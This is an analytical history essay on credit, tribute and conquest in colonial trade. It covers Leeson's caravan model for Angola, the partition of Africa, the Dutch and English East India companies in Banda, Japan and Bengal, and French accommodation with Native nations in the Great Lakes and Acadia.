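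A lender also has reasons to treat a borrower well. Dead or scattered villagers cannot collect rubber, so the caravan has reason to leave them unharmed and to try to stop others from attacking them. Leeson's evidence that lenders protected borrowers from others is thin. In his example, traders and chiefs from Bihe, in the Angolan highlands, attacked three caravans from Garenganze, a kingdom in what is now the southern Congo, because they thought its ruler had cheated them. This shows traders avenging their own losses, not a lender protecting a village that owed him goods.

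The villagers' reason for repaying is less clear. Leeson points out that the caravan could return and take whatever they had, so they would lose something by defaulting. But his payoffs leave out the work they would avoid by not hunting elephants. If avoiding that work was worth more to them than what the caravan could seize, they would do better to default, and a caravan that expected this would not lend. The German traveller Paul Pogge reported that traders waited months or years for payment. Leeson thinks villagers delayed to keep their stocks low, though ordinary reluctance to pay would look much the same.

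### What the caravans paid to enter

Some villages had much of their wealth in cattle and slaves, which they could not leave in the forest until a buyer came. Suppose robbing such a village is worth 40 to a caravan. The caravan will then trade on credit only if 60d is more than 40, so d must be above two-thirds. Caravans less patient than that will rob the village.

Leeson argues that these villages protected themselves by charging for entry. A caravan with a discount factor of 0.9 values the trade at 54, so it would pay up to 14 to trade instead of rob. Village headmen did demand such payments before they let anyone trade. Leeson calls the payments tribute, although the weaker party received them and its main threat was to refuse to trade.

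The payments worked like insurance premiums, in that peaceful caravans covered the losses caused by violent ones. If a robbery costs the village 20 and four caravans in five are peaceful, the four can make up the loss by paying 5 each. If only half are peaceful, the village needs 20 from each peaceful caravan, but caravans will pay no more than 14. Headmen often asked for things that would not attract the next robber, such as an ox to eat at once or a watch that merchants on the coast did not want.

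But Leeson also mentions that some headmen controlled the canoes at a river crossing or the supply of guides. They could have charged a toll for these even if no caravan had ever robbed anyone, and they were in a stronger position than the villages in his model.

### How good the evidence is

The travellers' accounts clearly show that traders in this region gave a great deal of credit. They are weaker evidence of why, because all the travellers were outsiders and Leeson has no villager's own account of keeping stocks low to deter thieves. Merchants on the coast also supplied the caravans on credit (Leeson 2004, an earlier version of *Trading with Bandits*), and the Hudson's Bay Company lent goods to hunters it had little chance of robbing. People with few savings may need an advance to spend months collecting ivory or rubber.

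Leeson's better evidence is about timing. The accounts rarely mention credit to villages in the first half of the century, when caravans mainly wanted slaves, and often mention it in the second half, when ivory, wax and rubber mattered more. His theory predicts this change because villagers could choose not to gather rubber but could not make themselves unavailable as captives. The simpler explanation, however, also predicts it, since a caravan could take captives away at once but had to wait for rubber. He also cites few accounts from before 1850, so the rarity of credit in them is weak evidence.

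Slave raiding continued. Portugal banned the export of slaves from Angola in 1836 and abolished slavery there in 1858, but traders kept selling people illegally on the coast and to other African communities. Credit could also lead to enslavement. When a chief failed to repay a trader named Hassani, the trader took ten men and ten goats to settle the debt.

Credit protects the weaker party only if the stronger one wants something that the weaker party has yet to produce and is willing to wait for it. A caravan that wanted rubber met both conditions. A slave raider did not, because the people he wanted were already in the village, and neither did a government that wanted territory, because it could take the land immediately.

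### The partition after 1880

Between about 1880 and 1914, European states took nearly all of Africa, leaving only Ethiopia and Liberia independent. Conquest had become easier, but the obstacles to it had diminished at different times, some of them decades earlier.

Steamships made it easier to travel up rivers but did not protect Europeans from malaria. A private expedition took steamers up the River Niger in 1832–34, and 83 per cent of its European members died. A government expedition in 1841–42 lost 35 per cent.

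European death rates began to fall in the 1840s. Doctors on the coast gave up heavy bleeding and large doses of mercury, and the navy began giving men quinine to prevent malaria. In the British squadron off West Africa, deaths fell from 65 per 1,000 a year in 1825–45 to 27 in 1858–67. In 1854 the steamer *Pleiad* went further up the Niger and its tributary the Benue than any Europeans had before, and nobody on board died. Curtin estimates that the new medical practices cut European deaths on shore by at least half. He calls them a "permissive factor", meaning they helped make the later conquests possible without directly causing them.

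Even this may be too strong for the French. *Malaria and French Imperialism* (1983) argues that they used surprisingly little quinine even in the early twentieth century, and that their death rates from malaria stayed high while their empire grew. In one campaign in the western Sudan, the French died at a rate of 280 per 1,000. They kept advancing by recruiting Africans in the territory they had just conquered and sending them to conquer the next. Curtin (1998), in *Disease and Empire*, also found that death rates improved mostly in barracks, where they fell by nearly 90 per cent between 1815 and 1914. European soldiers on tropical campaigns went on dying of disease as fast as ever.

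The dates also make it hard to treat quinine as the trigger. In 1865, about twenty years after quinine came into regular use, a British parliamentary committee recommended withdrawing from most of West Africa, partly because of disease. *Colonialism, malaria, and the decolonization of global health* reports that three men turned down the post of governor of the Gold Coast in 1874 because of the risk to their health, and that the man who accepted it died of malaria within the month. Britain had garrisoned Sierra Leone mainly with black troops since 1829, so sending fewer Europeans was not a new idea either.

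Weapons changed closer to the time of the partition. European armies adopted breech-loading rifles in the 1860s and 1870s, then repeating rifles and the Maxim machine gun in the 1880s and 1890s. A small column with these weapons could defeat a much larger army with muskets. African rulers could buy modern rifles too, if they found a seller. Samori Touré, who ruled a large state in what is now Guinea and its neighbours, bought repeating rifles, had his smiths copy them, and held out against the French until 1898. Ethiopia bought guns from several European suppliers and defeated an Italian army in 1896. In the Brussels Act of 1890, the European powers agreed to restrict the sale of modern firearms across most of tropical Africa, which made it harder for other rulers to buy them.

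Rivalry between Europeans had once helped African rulers by giving them more buyers and more sources of guns, but after 1880 it hurt them. European governments that had been content to trade now feared that France, Germany or another power would claim the territory and shut their merchants out, so they seized land that they might otherwise have left alone for years. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85 they agreed on rules for claiming more of the coast, and no African ruler took part.

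Weapons and rivalry fit the date of the partition better than steamers or quinine, but weapons and rivalry became important at almost the same time, so it is difficult to say how much each contributed. Portugal, one of the weaker European powers, took longer than most to establish control of the territory it claimed. Its official control of Moxico, part of the region where Leeson's caravans traded, began in 1895, and colonial rule there may not have been effective until about 1910. Villagers could limit what a passing robber took by keeping little ivory or rubber in store, but this helped much less against a government that intended to stay and wanted taxes and labour.

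## The Dutch and English East India companies

Unlike an Angolan caravan, a government could stay in one place, tax the people there and keep an army. From the seventeenth century, two European trading companies in Asia had the legal power to do these things. The Dutch East India Company (VOC) used that power to conquer the Banda Islands in 1621, yet twenty years later it let the Japanese government confine its staff to an artificial island in Nagasaki harbour. The English East India Company traded in India with the permission of Indian rulers for a century and a half, then took control of the taxes of Bengal, one of the country's richest provinces.

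### Merchants with the powers of a state

Elizabeth I chartered the English company on 31 December 1600, and the States General, the federal assembly of the Dutch Republic, chartered the Dutch company, known as the VOC, in 1602. Each charter gave the company a monopoly on its country's sea trade with Asia. The VOC could also build forts, hire soldiers, make treaties and wage war in the Republic's name. The English company gradually acquired similar powers over the seventeenth century. Historians call a company with such powers a company-state. The Hudson's Bay Company had a charter of the same kind but governed very little.

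The arrangement suited the Dutch government because investors paid for ships that could fight Spain and Portugal. It suited the investors because a monopoly might repay the cost of forts and warships, which an ordinary merchant could not afford. But a letter to Asia took most of a year to arrive, and the reply took just as long, so officials there could start a war months before the shareholders who paid for it heard about it. Jan Pieterszoon Coen, later the VOC's governor-general, told his directors in 1614 that they could not carry on trade without war, or war without trade.

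### The conquest of Banda

Nutmeg is the seed of a tree, and mace is the red covering around the seed. Het Scheepvaartmuseum, the maritime museum in Amsterdam, describes the Banda Islands as the only place where people grew the two spices until the mid-eighteenth century. The islanders depended on imported food and sold the spices to Javanese, Malay and other Asian merchants. When the Dutch arrived in 1599, they joined these merchants as buyers.

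The Dutch wanted to be the only buyer of Bandanese nutmeg. In 1609 a Dutch admiral landed to build a fort, and the Bandanese lured him into an ambush and killed him and 45 of his men. The VOC then forced the islanders into exclusive contracts. The Amboyna Conspiracy Trial's *Treaties, Trade and Violence* describes one from 1616, in which Bandanese representatives promised to hand over all their nutmeg and not to trade with the company's European or Asian rivals. The Dutch had just conquered Ai, one of the nutmeg islands, so the others had good reason to sign. But the English paid more and Asian merchants brought goods the islanders needed, which gave them a strong incentive to break the agreement.

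Coen arrived in 1621 with nearly 2,000 men, including Japanese mercenaries, and overran Great Banda, the largest island, in two days. Many of its people fled to the hills and kept fighting. According to the Atlas of Mutual Heritage, a catalogue of sites connected with the Dutch companies, the VOC tortured and executed 44 chiefs it suspected of plotting to kill Coen, and deported about 800 people to Batavia, its headquarters on Java. Most of those who died were killed by hunger and hardship in the mountains. The company then divided the nutmeg groves into plots and leased them to private planters who used slave labour (Miske 2023). The planters had to sell everything they grew to the VOC.

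### How many people Banda lost

The historian Willard Hanna wrote in 1978 that perhaps 15,000 people had lived on the Banda Islands and that no more than about 1,000 remained after the conquest. These are the figures usually given, but in *The Perkeniersstelsel*, a thesis on the plantations, Hsu (2021) disputes both. The 15,000 dates from 1599, when Banda was a busy port, and may include merchants waiting for the wind to change. Hanna gave no source for the 1,000. Hsu found that Coen reported 1,200 people killed or captured, while Martinus Sonck, the governor he left in charge, reported 1,615. In Hsu's view, the records do not support calling the conquest a massacre or a genocide.

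The letters do not support a claim this strong. Coen sent his figure on 6 May 1621, when Sonck still had months of fighting ahead, and a count of people killed or captured would miss those who starved in the hills. A smaller population before the war would also mean fewer deaths without reducing the share of people who died. The historian Hans Straver estimates that Great Banda had 4,500 to 5,000 people, of whom about 2,500 died of hunger and disease and 1,700 became slaves. By those figures, the island lost at least five-sixths of its free population.

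A German employee of the VOC counted 560 Bandanese on the islands in the 1630s, about half of them free, along with 1,919 slaves from elsewhere. Winn (2010) cites this count in *Slavery and cultural creativity in the Banda Islands* but considers the number killed or driven out uncertain. Some of the Bandanese missing from the islands were alive elsewhere. In *Preface of the Indonesian translation of Banda*, van Pagee (2024) reports being told by descendants that their ancestors had left before 1621 in a planned migration. Their community still lives on the Kei Islands, to the south-east. Van Pagee nevertheless calls the conquest an attempted genocide. The death toll may never be known, but most of the people who had owned the groves in 1599 had lost them by the end of 1621.

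### Why nutmeg invited conquest

The Hudson's Bay Company's post at York Factory drew its furs from nearly a million square kilometres of forest, whereas Great Banda covers about 26 square kilometres. Because the island was so small and nutmeg trees cannot move, the Dutch company could use a few ships and forts to watch everyone who came to buy nutmeg or bring the islanders food.

The company could also find other people to do the picking. A worker needed a bamboo pole, a basket, a knife, an oven and the ability to climb trees, and Hsu notes that even schoolchildren did the job. One official thought the whole industry needed about 2,000 workers, few enough for the VOC to import. Looking after the groves took more knowledge. According to Winn, the VOC brought several hundred Bandanese exiles back from Batavia because it needed their expertise. Like that of the Aleut sea otter hunters, their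 skill gave the conquerors a reason to keep them alive but did not make them free. In the 1630s the VOC tried to send Bandanese slaves away again, although, according to Hsu, they were its most productive workers.

The value of the conquest depended on keeping other buyers out. In an invented example, the VOC earns 20 a year when it competes with English and Asian merchants, and would earn 70 a year as the only buyer, after paying for forts and slaves. If conquest costs 200, the extra 50 a year repays it in four years, and a company with a discount factor above 0.8 will choose to conquer. Patience made Leeson's caravans more likely to lend than to rob, but it made the VOC more likely to attack, because the company paid for the war first and collected the profit for decades afterwards.

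This also helps explain why the company could accept such a destructive war. *Colonisation and Cultivation* (2026), a study of nutmeg growing before and after 1621, finds that methods stayed much the same and productivity stagnated or fell. A merchant in a competitive market would have regretted that, but a monopolist wants to limit supply. Hsu found that the company's usual problem in the first twenty years of Dutch rule was too much nutmeg. The Dutch cut down the trees on Run, where the English had had a fort.

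English competition endangered the Bandanese, unlike the French competition that had helped the Cree hunters on Hudson Bay. The VOC could shut out its rivals by capturing a few small islands, and English offers to the Bandanese gave it a stronger motive to do so.

### Confinement in Japan and defeat in Taiwan

The VOC opened a trading post at Hirado in western Japan in 1609. It soon learned how little force it could use there. In 1628 Pieter Nuyts, its governor in Taiwan, quarrelled with Japanese merchants, and the Japanese government stopped the company's trade. To restart it, the VOC handed Nuyts over in 1632, and the Japanese held him for four years.

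Japan expelled the Portuguese in 1639 because it feared Catholic missionaries. Two years later it moved the Dutch to Dejima, an artificial island about 120 metres long and 75 wide in Nagasaki harbour. The staff needed permission to cross the guarded bridge into the city, and their chief had to travel to the capital every year to pay his respects to the shogun, Japan's military ruler. The Dutch company accepted these terms until it was dissolved in 1799, and Dutch traders stayed on Dejima into the 1850s.

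The VOC put up with humiliation in Japan because the trade supplied silver and later copper, which it used to buy textiles and other goods elsewhere in Asia. The company could not seize the mines. It had a few thousand soldiers in all of Asia, while the shogun had sent more than 100,000 men against a peasant rebellion in 1638. Dutch warships could have raided the coast, but the shogun could then have closed the market to the Dutch and relied on the Chinese merchants who also came to Nagasaki.

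In Taiwan, the VOC both conquered and lost. It built a base there in 1624, brought many of the island's Indigenous villages under its control and taxed Chinese settlers. When some settlers rebelled in 1652, the Dutch and their Indigenous allies killed several thousand of them. The company still relied on Chinese middlemen. Hsu writes that it had earlier tried to push them out of the deerskin trade and then could not collect enough skins before the winds changed.

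In 1661 Zheng Chenggong, a Chinese commander also known as Koxinga, landed on Taiwan with about 25,000 men. He was losing a war against China's new Qing rulers and needed a base. The Dutch fort had about 1,000 soldiers and held out for nine months before it surrendered in February 1662. In *Lost Colony* (2011), the historian Tonio Andrade argues that Zheng's troops matched the Dutch in guns and discipline. The Dutch had better-designed forts and ships that could sail closer to the wind, but these advantages only delayed their defeat.

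The directors in Amsterdam were no kinder in 1641 than in 1621. They accepted Japanese terms because Japan could refuse theirs.

### English trade under the Mughals

The English company's main business was Indian cotton cloth. The Mughal Empire ruled most of India, had perhaps 100 million subjects or more, and could field huge armies. From the 1610s the English traded at Surat, on the west coast, with the emperor's permission. Sir Thomas Roe, the English ambassador to his court, advised the company to avoid garrisons and wars on land and to seek its profit at sea.

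The company followed this advice for about seventy years. Then Sir Josiah Child, who dominated its management in London, decided that a short war would win it a fortified base in Bengal and end disputes over customs duties. In 1686 he sent a small fleet and several hundred soldiers. Many of the English died of disease, and they had to abandon Bengal. A Mughal naval commander also landed on the company's island of Bombay and besieged its fort for more than a year.

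In 1690 the emperor Aurangzeb pardoned the English company after its envoys begged for forgiveness and agreed to pay a fine of 150,000 rupees. The Mughals were stronger on land, and he could have shut the company out altogether. He probably let it return because it paid for Indian goods in silver and because its ships could attack Muslim pilgrims on their way to Mecca.

The company went back to Bengal in 1690 and settled at what became Calcutta, which it fortified a few years later. It already held Madras and Bombay. Indian merchants and weavers moved to all three towns, partly for work and partly for safety. In 1717 a later emperor excused the company from customs duties in Bengal in return for 3,000 rupees a year. Its employees also used the exemption for their private trade, which cost the ruler of Bengal revenue.

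### From permission to conquest

After Aurangzeb died in 1707, provincial governors, including the nawab (governor) of Bengal, kept more of their revenue and effectively became rulers. The emperor could no longer send an army to punish a foreign company, but the nawab still had his own army.

War between Britain and France gave both countries' companies a reason to build armies in India. The French captured Madras in 1746, then used about 1,000 men, most of them Indian, to rout a local ruler's army about ten times as large. Both companies began hiring more sepoys, Indian infantry drilled in the European way. They lent these troops to rival claimants to Indian thrones in exchange for money, land or the right to collect taxes.

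In June 1756 Siraj ud-Daula, the new nawab of Bengal, captured Calcutta. He objected to the company's unauthorised work on its fortifications and to its abuse of the customs exemption. The company had troops at Madras ready for a war with France, and the Royal Navy had a squadron there. Robert Clive took some of these forces north and recaptured Calcutta in January 1757.

The company's officials then joined a plot against the nawab. Their partners included Mir Jafar, one of his generals, and the Jagat Seths, a family of bankers who handled much of the province's revenue and whom the nawab had threatened. At Plassey on 23 June 1757, Clive had about 3,000 men against some 50,000. Most of the nawab's army stood aside, as Mir Jafar had promised, and the company lost fewer than 30 dead. Mir Jafar became nawab and paid large sums in return. Clive alone received £234,000, while the company paid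 a junior clerk £5 a year.

Three years later the company replaced Mir Jafar with his son-in-law, Mir Qasim. He complained that the company's men paid no duties on their private trade while Indian merchants did, and in 1763 he abolished the duties for everyone. The council in Calcutta demanded that he tax the Indian merchants again, and the quarrel led to war. Mir Qasim found allies in the ruler of Awadh, the neighbouring province, and in the Mughal emperor, Shah Alam II. The company's army of about 7,000, mostly sepoys, defeated them at Buxar in October 1764. More than 800 of the company's men were killed or wounded in the fighting.

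In August 1765 Shah Alam granted the company the *diwani*, the right to collect the revenue of Bengal, Bihar and part of Orissa. The company promised him 2.6 million rupees a year.

### Buying goods with the sellers' taxes

Clive sent the directors a forecast in September 1765. A lakh is 100,000 rupees.

| Clive's forecast for one year | Lakhs of rupees |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 250 |
| Civil and military costs | −60 |
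| Allowance to the nawab | −42 |
| Payment to the emperor | −26 |
| Left for the company | 122 |

The remaining 122 lakhs came to about £1.65 million. Before Plassey, the company paid for Bengal's cloth and silk largely with silver from Europe. Now it could pay with the taxes, and it almost stopped sending silver to Bengal. Officials called the money they set aside for buying goods "the investment".

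Suppose a village sells cloth to the English East India Company for 60 rupees and food to its soldiers for 40, then pays the company 100 rupees in tax. Each sale looks like trade, but by the end of the year the village has given up the cloth and food and kept none of the money. The company has a cargo for London, a fed army and its original 100 rupees, which it can spend the same way next year. The nawabs had taxed Bengal too, but they spent most of the money there.

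The weavers also lost bargaining power. William Bolts, a former company employee, wrote in 1772 that the company's agents forced weavers to accept prices at least 15 per cent below the market and punished those who sold to others. The company had expelled Bolts from Bengal, so he had a motive to exaggerate. But its officials now controlled the courts and police, so they could easily have done what he described.

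Tax revenue also paid for more soldiers. The company's three Indian armies grew from about 18,000 men in 1763 to more than 150,000 in 1805, and each conquest added taxpayers whose taxes could fund the next one.

The shareholders did less well than Clive had promised. Military costs quickly exceeded his forecast, and in 1773 the company needed a £1.4 million loan from the British government to survive. By then, its officials had brought fortunes home. The conquest of Bengal looks like a doubtful investment if one counts only the company's accounts, but the men who decided on it also stood to profit personally.

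### The famine of 1769–70

The rains failed in 1769, and people starved across much of Bengal and Bihar through 1770. Warren Hastings, who became governor in 1772, reported that at least a third of the inhabitants had died, and later writers took this to mean ten million deaths. Nobody had counted the population before the famine, and officials who found an empty village could not easily tell whether its people had died or left. The historian Rajat Datta, working from local records, has estimated about 1.2 million deaths.

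The company did not cause the drought, so its responsibility depends mainly on how it handled taxes and grain. W. W. Hunter, a British official who studied the records in the 1860s, found that it forgave less than 5 per cent of the land tax in the famine year and added 10 per cent for the next. Hastings, the company's governor, wrote that the revenue of 1771 was higher than that of 1768 because officials had kept it up by force. One method was to charge surviving villagers for the taxes of neighbours who had died or fled. The company also bought rice for its troops, and people at the time accused its employees of hoarding grain for profit. The hoarding charge is harder to prove than the one about taxes, which Hastings's account supports.

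A ruler who lives off a population's taxes should want the taxpayers to survive. Mancur Olson called this an encompassing interest. The English company had such an interest in Bengal but did little to act on it. Its officials expected to go home rich within a few years, and the directors, who might have taken a longer view, were half a year away and wanted the money. The harm reduced the company's later income because much farmland lay empty for years.

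### Why traders became rulers

P. J. Marshall's *East Indian Fortunes* (1976) traces how the English company's employees made their money in Bengal through private trade and gifts. Their profit is the best explanation for the war with Mir Qasim, which began over their exemption from duties. It explains less about why the company began overthrowing rulers when it did, since its employees had traded privately for a century before Plassey without overthrowing anyone.

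Rivalry with France fits the timing better, because it put trained troops and a naval squadron within reach of Calcutta in 1757. The British government paid for the squadron, so British taxpayers partly funded a war that enriched Clive. But the company kept expanding after 1761, by which time the British had broken French power in India.

Other historians, including C. A. Bayly, give much of the credit or blame to Indians who worked with the company. Indian bankers financed it, and most of its soldiers were Indian. Without the plot against Siraj, Clive would probably have lost at Plassey or never marched. The bankers seem to have wanted a different nawab, not a foreign government, and they misjudged what the plot would lead to. Mir Qasim had the heads of the Jagat Seth family killed in 1763, and the company later took over the treasury business that the family had profited from.

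In *The Company-State* (2011), Philip Stern argues that the English company had been a government since the seventeenth century, so he rejects the usual question of when its merchants became rulers. The company made laws, ran courts, collected taxes and raised militias in Bombay, Madras and the Atlantic island of St Helena, and its leaders considered this their proper work. The war of 1686 supports his argument, since Child was already trying to win a territorial base by force. Stern's account explains why the company knew how to govern a province when it got one, but not why force failed in 1690 and succeeded in 1757. That difference depended on the new armies and the weakness of the Mughals.

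### Who was the stronger party?

The political scientist J. C. Sharman, in *Empires of the Weak* (2019), argues that Europeans had no general military superiority in Asia before the later eighteenth century. He disputes a well-known theory that guns, drill and modern forts, developed in Europe's own wars, gave Europeans the means to conquer elsewhere. Sharman points out that Europeans sent only small forces overseas, which seldom fought the way the theory describes, and that Asian states had guns too. Europeans could stay because they were willing to defer to powerful rulers, because those rulers cared more about land than the sea, and because they found local allies.

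Aurangzeb's victory, Dejima and the loss of Taiwan all support Sharman's argument. Even on Banda, Hsu found that the Dutch fought badly once they left the coast and that the islanders had muskets, some of them bought from VOC soldiers. Hsu also found that Sonck eventually stopped hunting the islanders and tried to make them flee instead. Sharman's argument explains the outcome there less well, because the Bandanese could not win against a fleet that controlled their food supply, whatever happened in the hills. Andrade's evidence on ships and forts suggests that Europeans had some real advantages, though too few to defeat a large state.

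If Sharman is right, the Europeans were the weaker party in some of the best-known examples of their peaceful trade with Asians. The VOC in Japan and the English under Aurangzeb traded because they could not conquer. Counting them as superior powers that showed restraint would make restraint look far more common than it was. These cases are instead evidence of how stronger Asian rulers treated weaker Europeans. The shogun and the Mughal emperor could have seized the Europeans' goods at any time, but they usually chose to tax or regulate the trade because merchants who lost a cargo would not bring another.

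The English company gained its superiority late, and never through weapons alone. The southern Indian state of Mysore had trained infantry and war rockets, and in 1780 it destroyed a company force at Pollilur. The company finally defeated Mysore in 1799 and the Marathas, its last major rivals in central and western India, in 1818. Both opponents had good artillery, but neither could match the taxes the company collected in Bengal or the credit this revenue gave it, so the company could lose a battle, hire another army and continue the war.

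## French accommodation in the Great Lakes and Acadia

In the interior of North America, France had nothing like Bengal's taxes to pay for an army. It claimed the Great Lakes and the Mississippi valley, but in 1700 its Canadian colony had only about 15,000 settlers, nearly all along the St Lawrence River. Further west, a few hundred traders, soldiers and priests lived among tens of thousands of Native people. *The Middle Ground* (White 1991) describes how the two sides dealt with each other. The title refers both to the region and to the shared customs that people invented there.

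### Refugees and a colony short of soldiers

White's opening chapter, *Refugees*, begins with a war that Europeans did not direct. The Iroquois, a confederacy of five nations south of Lake Ontario, wanted beaver, hunting land and captives to replace their dead. Between 1649 and the mid-1660s they attacked peoples across the Great Lakes, where epidemics had already killed tens of thousands. Survivors fled west and crowded into places such as Green Bay, in present-day Wisconsin. Most spoke Algonquian languages, and they included Ottawas, Potawatomis and Miamis. The refugees badly needed guns. When Miami warriors caught up with an Iroquois party that had carried off their families, they had to lay an ambush because only the Iroquois had firearms.

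The French needed these refugees just as much, first to fight the Iroquois and later the British, who had more than 200,000 colonists by 1700. In *O middle ground*, a Portuguese translation of his second chapter, White (2020) argues that the middle ground existed because neither side could get what it wanted from the other by force. Each had to persuade the other by appealing to what it thought the other believed. These guesses were often wrong, but a custom based on a mistake still worked if both sides accepted it.

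The French and their Native allies both called the French governor a father and the allies his children. The French took this to mean that he gave orders and they obeyed. The Ottawas thought a father should be kind and generous and had no right to compel anyone.

### Covering the dead

In 1684 alone, France's Algonquian allies killed 39 French traders. Some died in robberies, some in quarrels over debts or presents, and some because they were taking guns to their killers' enemies. No court or police force in the region could deal with these deaths.

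The French and the Algonquian peoples had nearly opposite rules about killing. French law required the death of a murderer, but a soldier who killed in war owed nothing once the battle was over. Algonquian peoples avenged killings by enemies, but when the killer was an ally, they preferred that his people "cover the dead" with gifts to the victim's relatives, or "raise" the dead by giving the relatives a captive in the victim's place. They held the killer's whole group responsible, while the French wanted to know which man had done it.

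In 1682 or 1683, a Menominee man and several sons of Achiganaga, a Chippewa leader, robbed and killed two Frenchmen on the south shore of Lake Superior. Daniel Dulhut, a French officer, arrested them and refused an offer of captives. He then asked leaders of several nations to sit as a jury at Michilimackinac, a trading centre between Lakes Huron and Michigan. The leaders cooperated, apparently expecting him to accept compensation once the ritual was over. When he instead told them to execute the prisoners themselves, which would have meant war with the prisoners' relatives, they were too shocked to reply.

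Dulhut planned to execute three men himself, but French traders nearby warned him that the men's relatives would take revenge on the traders. He reduced the number to two, one for each dead Frenchman, and claimed that this was the Indians' own practice. He carried out the sentence with 48 Frenchmen behind him and 400 warriors watching. The Ottawas and their Huron-Petun neighbours then treated the executions as two more killings to settle, and gave belts of shell beads to the French and to the families of the executed men. Dulhut also gave presents to Achiganaga, whose son he had just killed.

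The only detailed account is a letter Dulhut wrote to justify himself. He may have exaggerated his firmness, but he had little reason to invent the presents, since they weakened his claim to have enforced French law.

By 1706 both sides had more practice at accommodation. That year Ottawas at Detroit attacked the Miamis, who took shelter in the French fort. The French fired on the Ottawas, and angry warriors killed a priest and a soldier. Governor Vaudreuil demanded the head of Le Pesant, the old chief who had urged the attack, although he knew that no Ottawa leader had the authority to hand him over. The commander at Detroit and some of Le Pesant's rivals resolved this by treating him as a captive given to replace the dead. He surrendered in September 1707 and escaped from the fort that same night. Vaudreuil did not believe that Le Pesant, who was nearly seventy and famously fat, had got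 past the sentries without help.

This satisfied the French and the Ottawas, but the Miamis had wanted Le Pesant dead, and they soon killed people from both groups. The captives whom allies gave away under the custom of raising the dead had no more say in the bargain than the people whom African merchants sold to European captains.

### Why France paid for a losing trade

By the late 1690s Canada was producing more beaver than European hatters wanted. According to Western Michigan University, the trade sometimes lost money because the French Crown guaranteed the price of furs. In 1696 Louis XIV ordered his officials to close most of the western posts. He changed his mind a few years later, and the French founded Detroit in 1701 even though the glut had not ended.

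The posts now had a military purpose. *The Fur Trade*, an account of the French posts, says France wanted the posts to secure Native alliances and stop the British and Iroquois from expanding west. France could not easily give up the trade and keep the alliances. In his chapter *The fur trade*, White notes that goods changed hands almost every time the French and their allies planned a war, settled a killing, asked for help in a famine or married. A French official who stopped the flow of goods would have looked like a father abandoning his children.

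He would also have sent them to the British. In 1695 Ottawas and Huron-Petuns held secret peace talks with the Iroquois, encouraged by English promises of much cheaper goods. French competition had raised fur prices on Hudson Bay, and British competition raised the price France had to pay for military help around the Great Lakes. In 1706 Vaudreuil warned that a war with the Ottawas would be expensive and that France would lose a loyal ally and a considerable trade.

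### Whether the French were the stronger party

Deloria, in *What Is the Middle Ground Anyway*, connects middle grounds with roughly equal power and says they break down when power shifts decisively. Several historians think even rough equality overstates French power. In 1671 a French envoy, Saint-Lusson, held a ceremony at Sault Sainte Marie claiming the region for his king and its peoples as subjects. Witgen argues that such rituals, and the missionaries' writings, let the French imagine the country as part of New France when it was Native space. Pekka Hämäläinen argues more broadly in *Indigenous Continent* (2022) that Native nations controlled most of North America long after Europeans claimed to own it. McDonnell, in *Masters of Empire*, retells Great Lakes history from a Native perspective, centred on the Ottawas of Michilimackinac.

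The deaths of the 39 traders and Vaudreuil's inability to get hold of Le Pesant support these historians' view. A French officer could not have stayed long in a village that wanted him gone, and he relied on Native people for food, transport and most of his fighting men.

Even so, the French had some power over their allies. Nicolas Perrot, a French trader and envoy, told western peoples that they would have to return to stone hatchets if the governor abandoned them. That was a serious threat to people whose enemies had guns. France could also destroy a nation when enough other nations helped. In 1730 French troops and a much larger number of Native allies trapped several hundred Fox people on the Illinois prairie and killed most of them, including women and children.

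The French were therefore strong only in coalition with Native nations, and their gifts and ceremonies helped keep the coalition together. The middle ground is good evidence of how two sides behave when they need each other, but much weaker evidence of how a dominant power behaves, because the region had no dominant power until after 1760.

### Acadian farmers and the Mi'kmaq

The French in Acadia, around the Bay of Fundy, were farmers, and farmers usually wanted land. The French population grew from about 500 in 1671 to about 16,000 in 1755, while the Mi'kmaq numbered no more than 3,500. The two peoples still lived in unusual peace for more than a century, traded furs and game for farm produce and cloth, and often intermarried.

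In *Trade or raid*, Candela and Geloso explain French accommodation partly by who would have paid for a war. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a colony has 1,000 people, and 100 of them could each gain land worth 30 from a war costing 5,000. If those 100 must pay for the war, each spends 50 and loses 20. If the whole colony shares the cost, everyone pays 5, so the 100 gain 25 each and the other 900 lose 5 each. If taxpayers in Europe pay, the 100 keep the full 30 each.

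Quebec was close to the last case. In 1665, when Quebec had 3,215 colonists, the French Crown sent 1,200 soldiers, who went on to fight the Mohawks, one of the Iroquois nations. Acadia got no such help. France neglected it, and Britain barely governed it after taking over in 1713. Acadian assemblies of household heads needed near-unanimous agreement, so they were unlikely to approve such a war. Mi'kmaw leaders also had to agree unanimously on war or peace, and unhappy families could join another band.

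The other part of the explanation is that the Acadians farmed land reclaimed from the sea. They built dykes about five feet high along the coast, with wooden gates that let fresh water drain and kept the sea out. They left the wooded uplands to the Mi'kmaq, although much of that land was also suitable for farming. Candela and Geloso treat the dykes as a kind of promise to keep the peace, because people who expected a war would not have invested so much in them.

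But the marshes may have mattered more than the assemblies. Drained marsh yielded about 15 bushels of grain an acre, against fewer than 9 on Quebec's farms, and nobody had to clear trees from it. With such land available, Acadians had little reason to fight for the uplands under any form of government. Acadia differed from other colonies in both its land and its government, so we cannot tell from its case which one kept the peace. *Trade or raid* also goes too far in saying that violence between the two peoples was non-existent. In 1750 a French priest and his Mi'kmaq allies burned the Acadian village of Beaubassin to make its people move to French-held territory.

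The Acadians lost their land in 1755. New Englanders had traded with them for decades but had wanted their farms since the 1710s. As war with France approached, Massachusetts pressed for their removal, and the lieutenant governor of Nova Scotia gave the order. British forces deported about 7,000 people, and some 3,500 more fled. Candela and Geloso report that London had explicitly disapproved but ended up paying. By the time new settlers arrived, some of the land had gone back to marsh, and they did not know how to maintain the dykes.

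Conditions then got worse for the Mi'kmaq. British settlers took their village sites for farms, mills and shipyards, and colonial governments usually sided with the settlers. Candela and Geloso count this as support for their theory, since an army and a treasury backed the newcomers. Some of the timing also supports the theory. Britain paid to found Halifax in 1749, and a war with the Mi'kmaq began that year, before the deportation. Patterson (1993), in *Indian-White Relations in Nova Scotia, 1749-61*, rejects the idea that Native people were passive victims. By 1760, however, the Mi'kmaq had also lost France as an ally, which would have weakened them whoever the new settlers were.

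### What Britain did without a rival

France surrendered Canada in 1760 and gave up its claims east of the Mississippi in 1763. The trader Alexander Henry reached Michilimackinac in 1761, and a Chippewa leader there told him, "although you have conquered the French, you have not yet conquered us". In *Alexander Henry's Travels and Adventures in the Years 1760–1776*, the leader adds that the British king had sent no presents and made no treaty, so the two peoples were still at war. Henry published this almost fifty years later, so the exact words are doubtful, but other Native leaders made the same complaint about presents.

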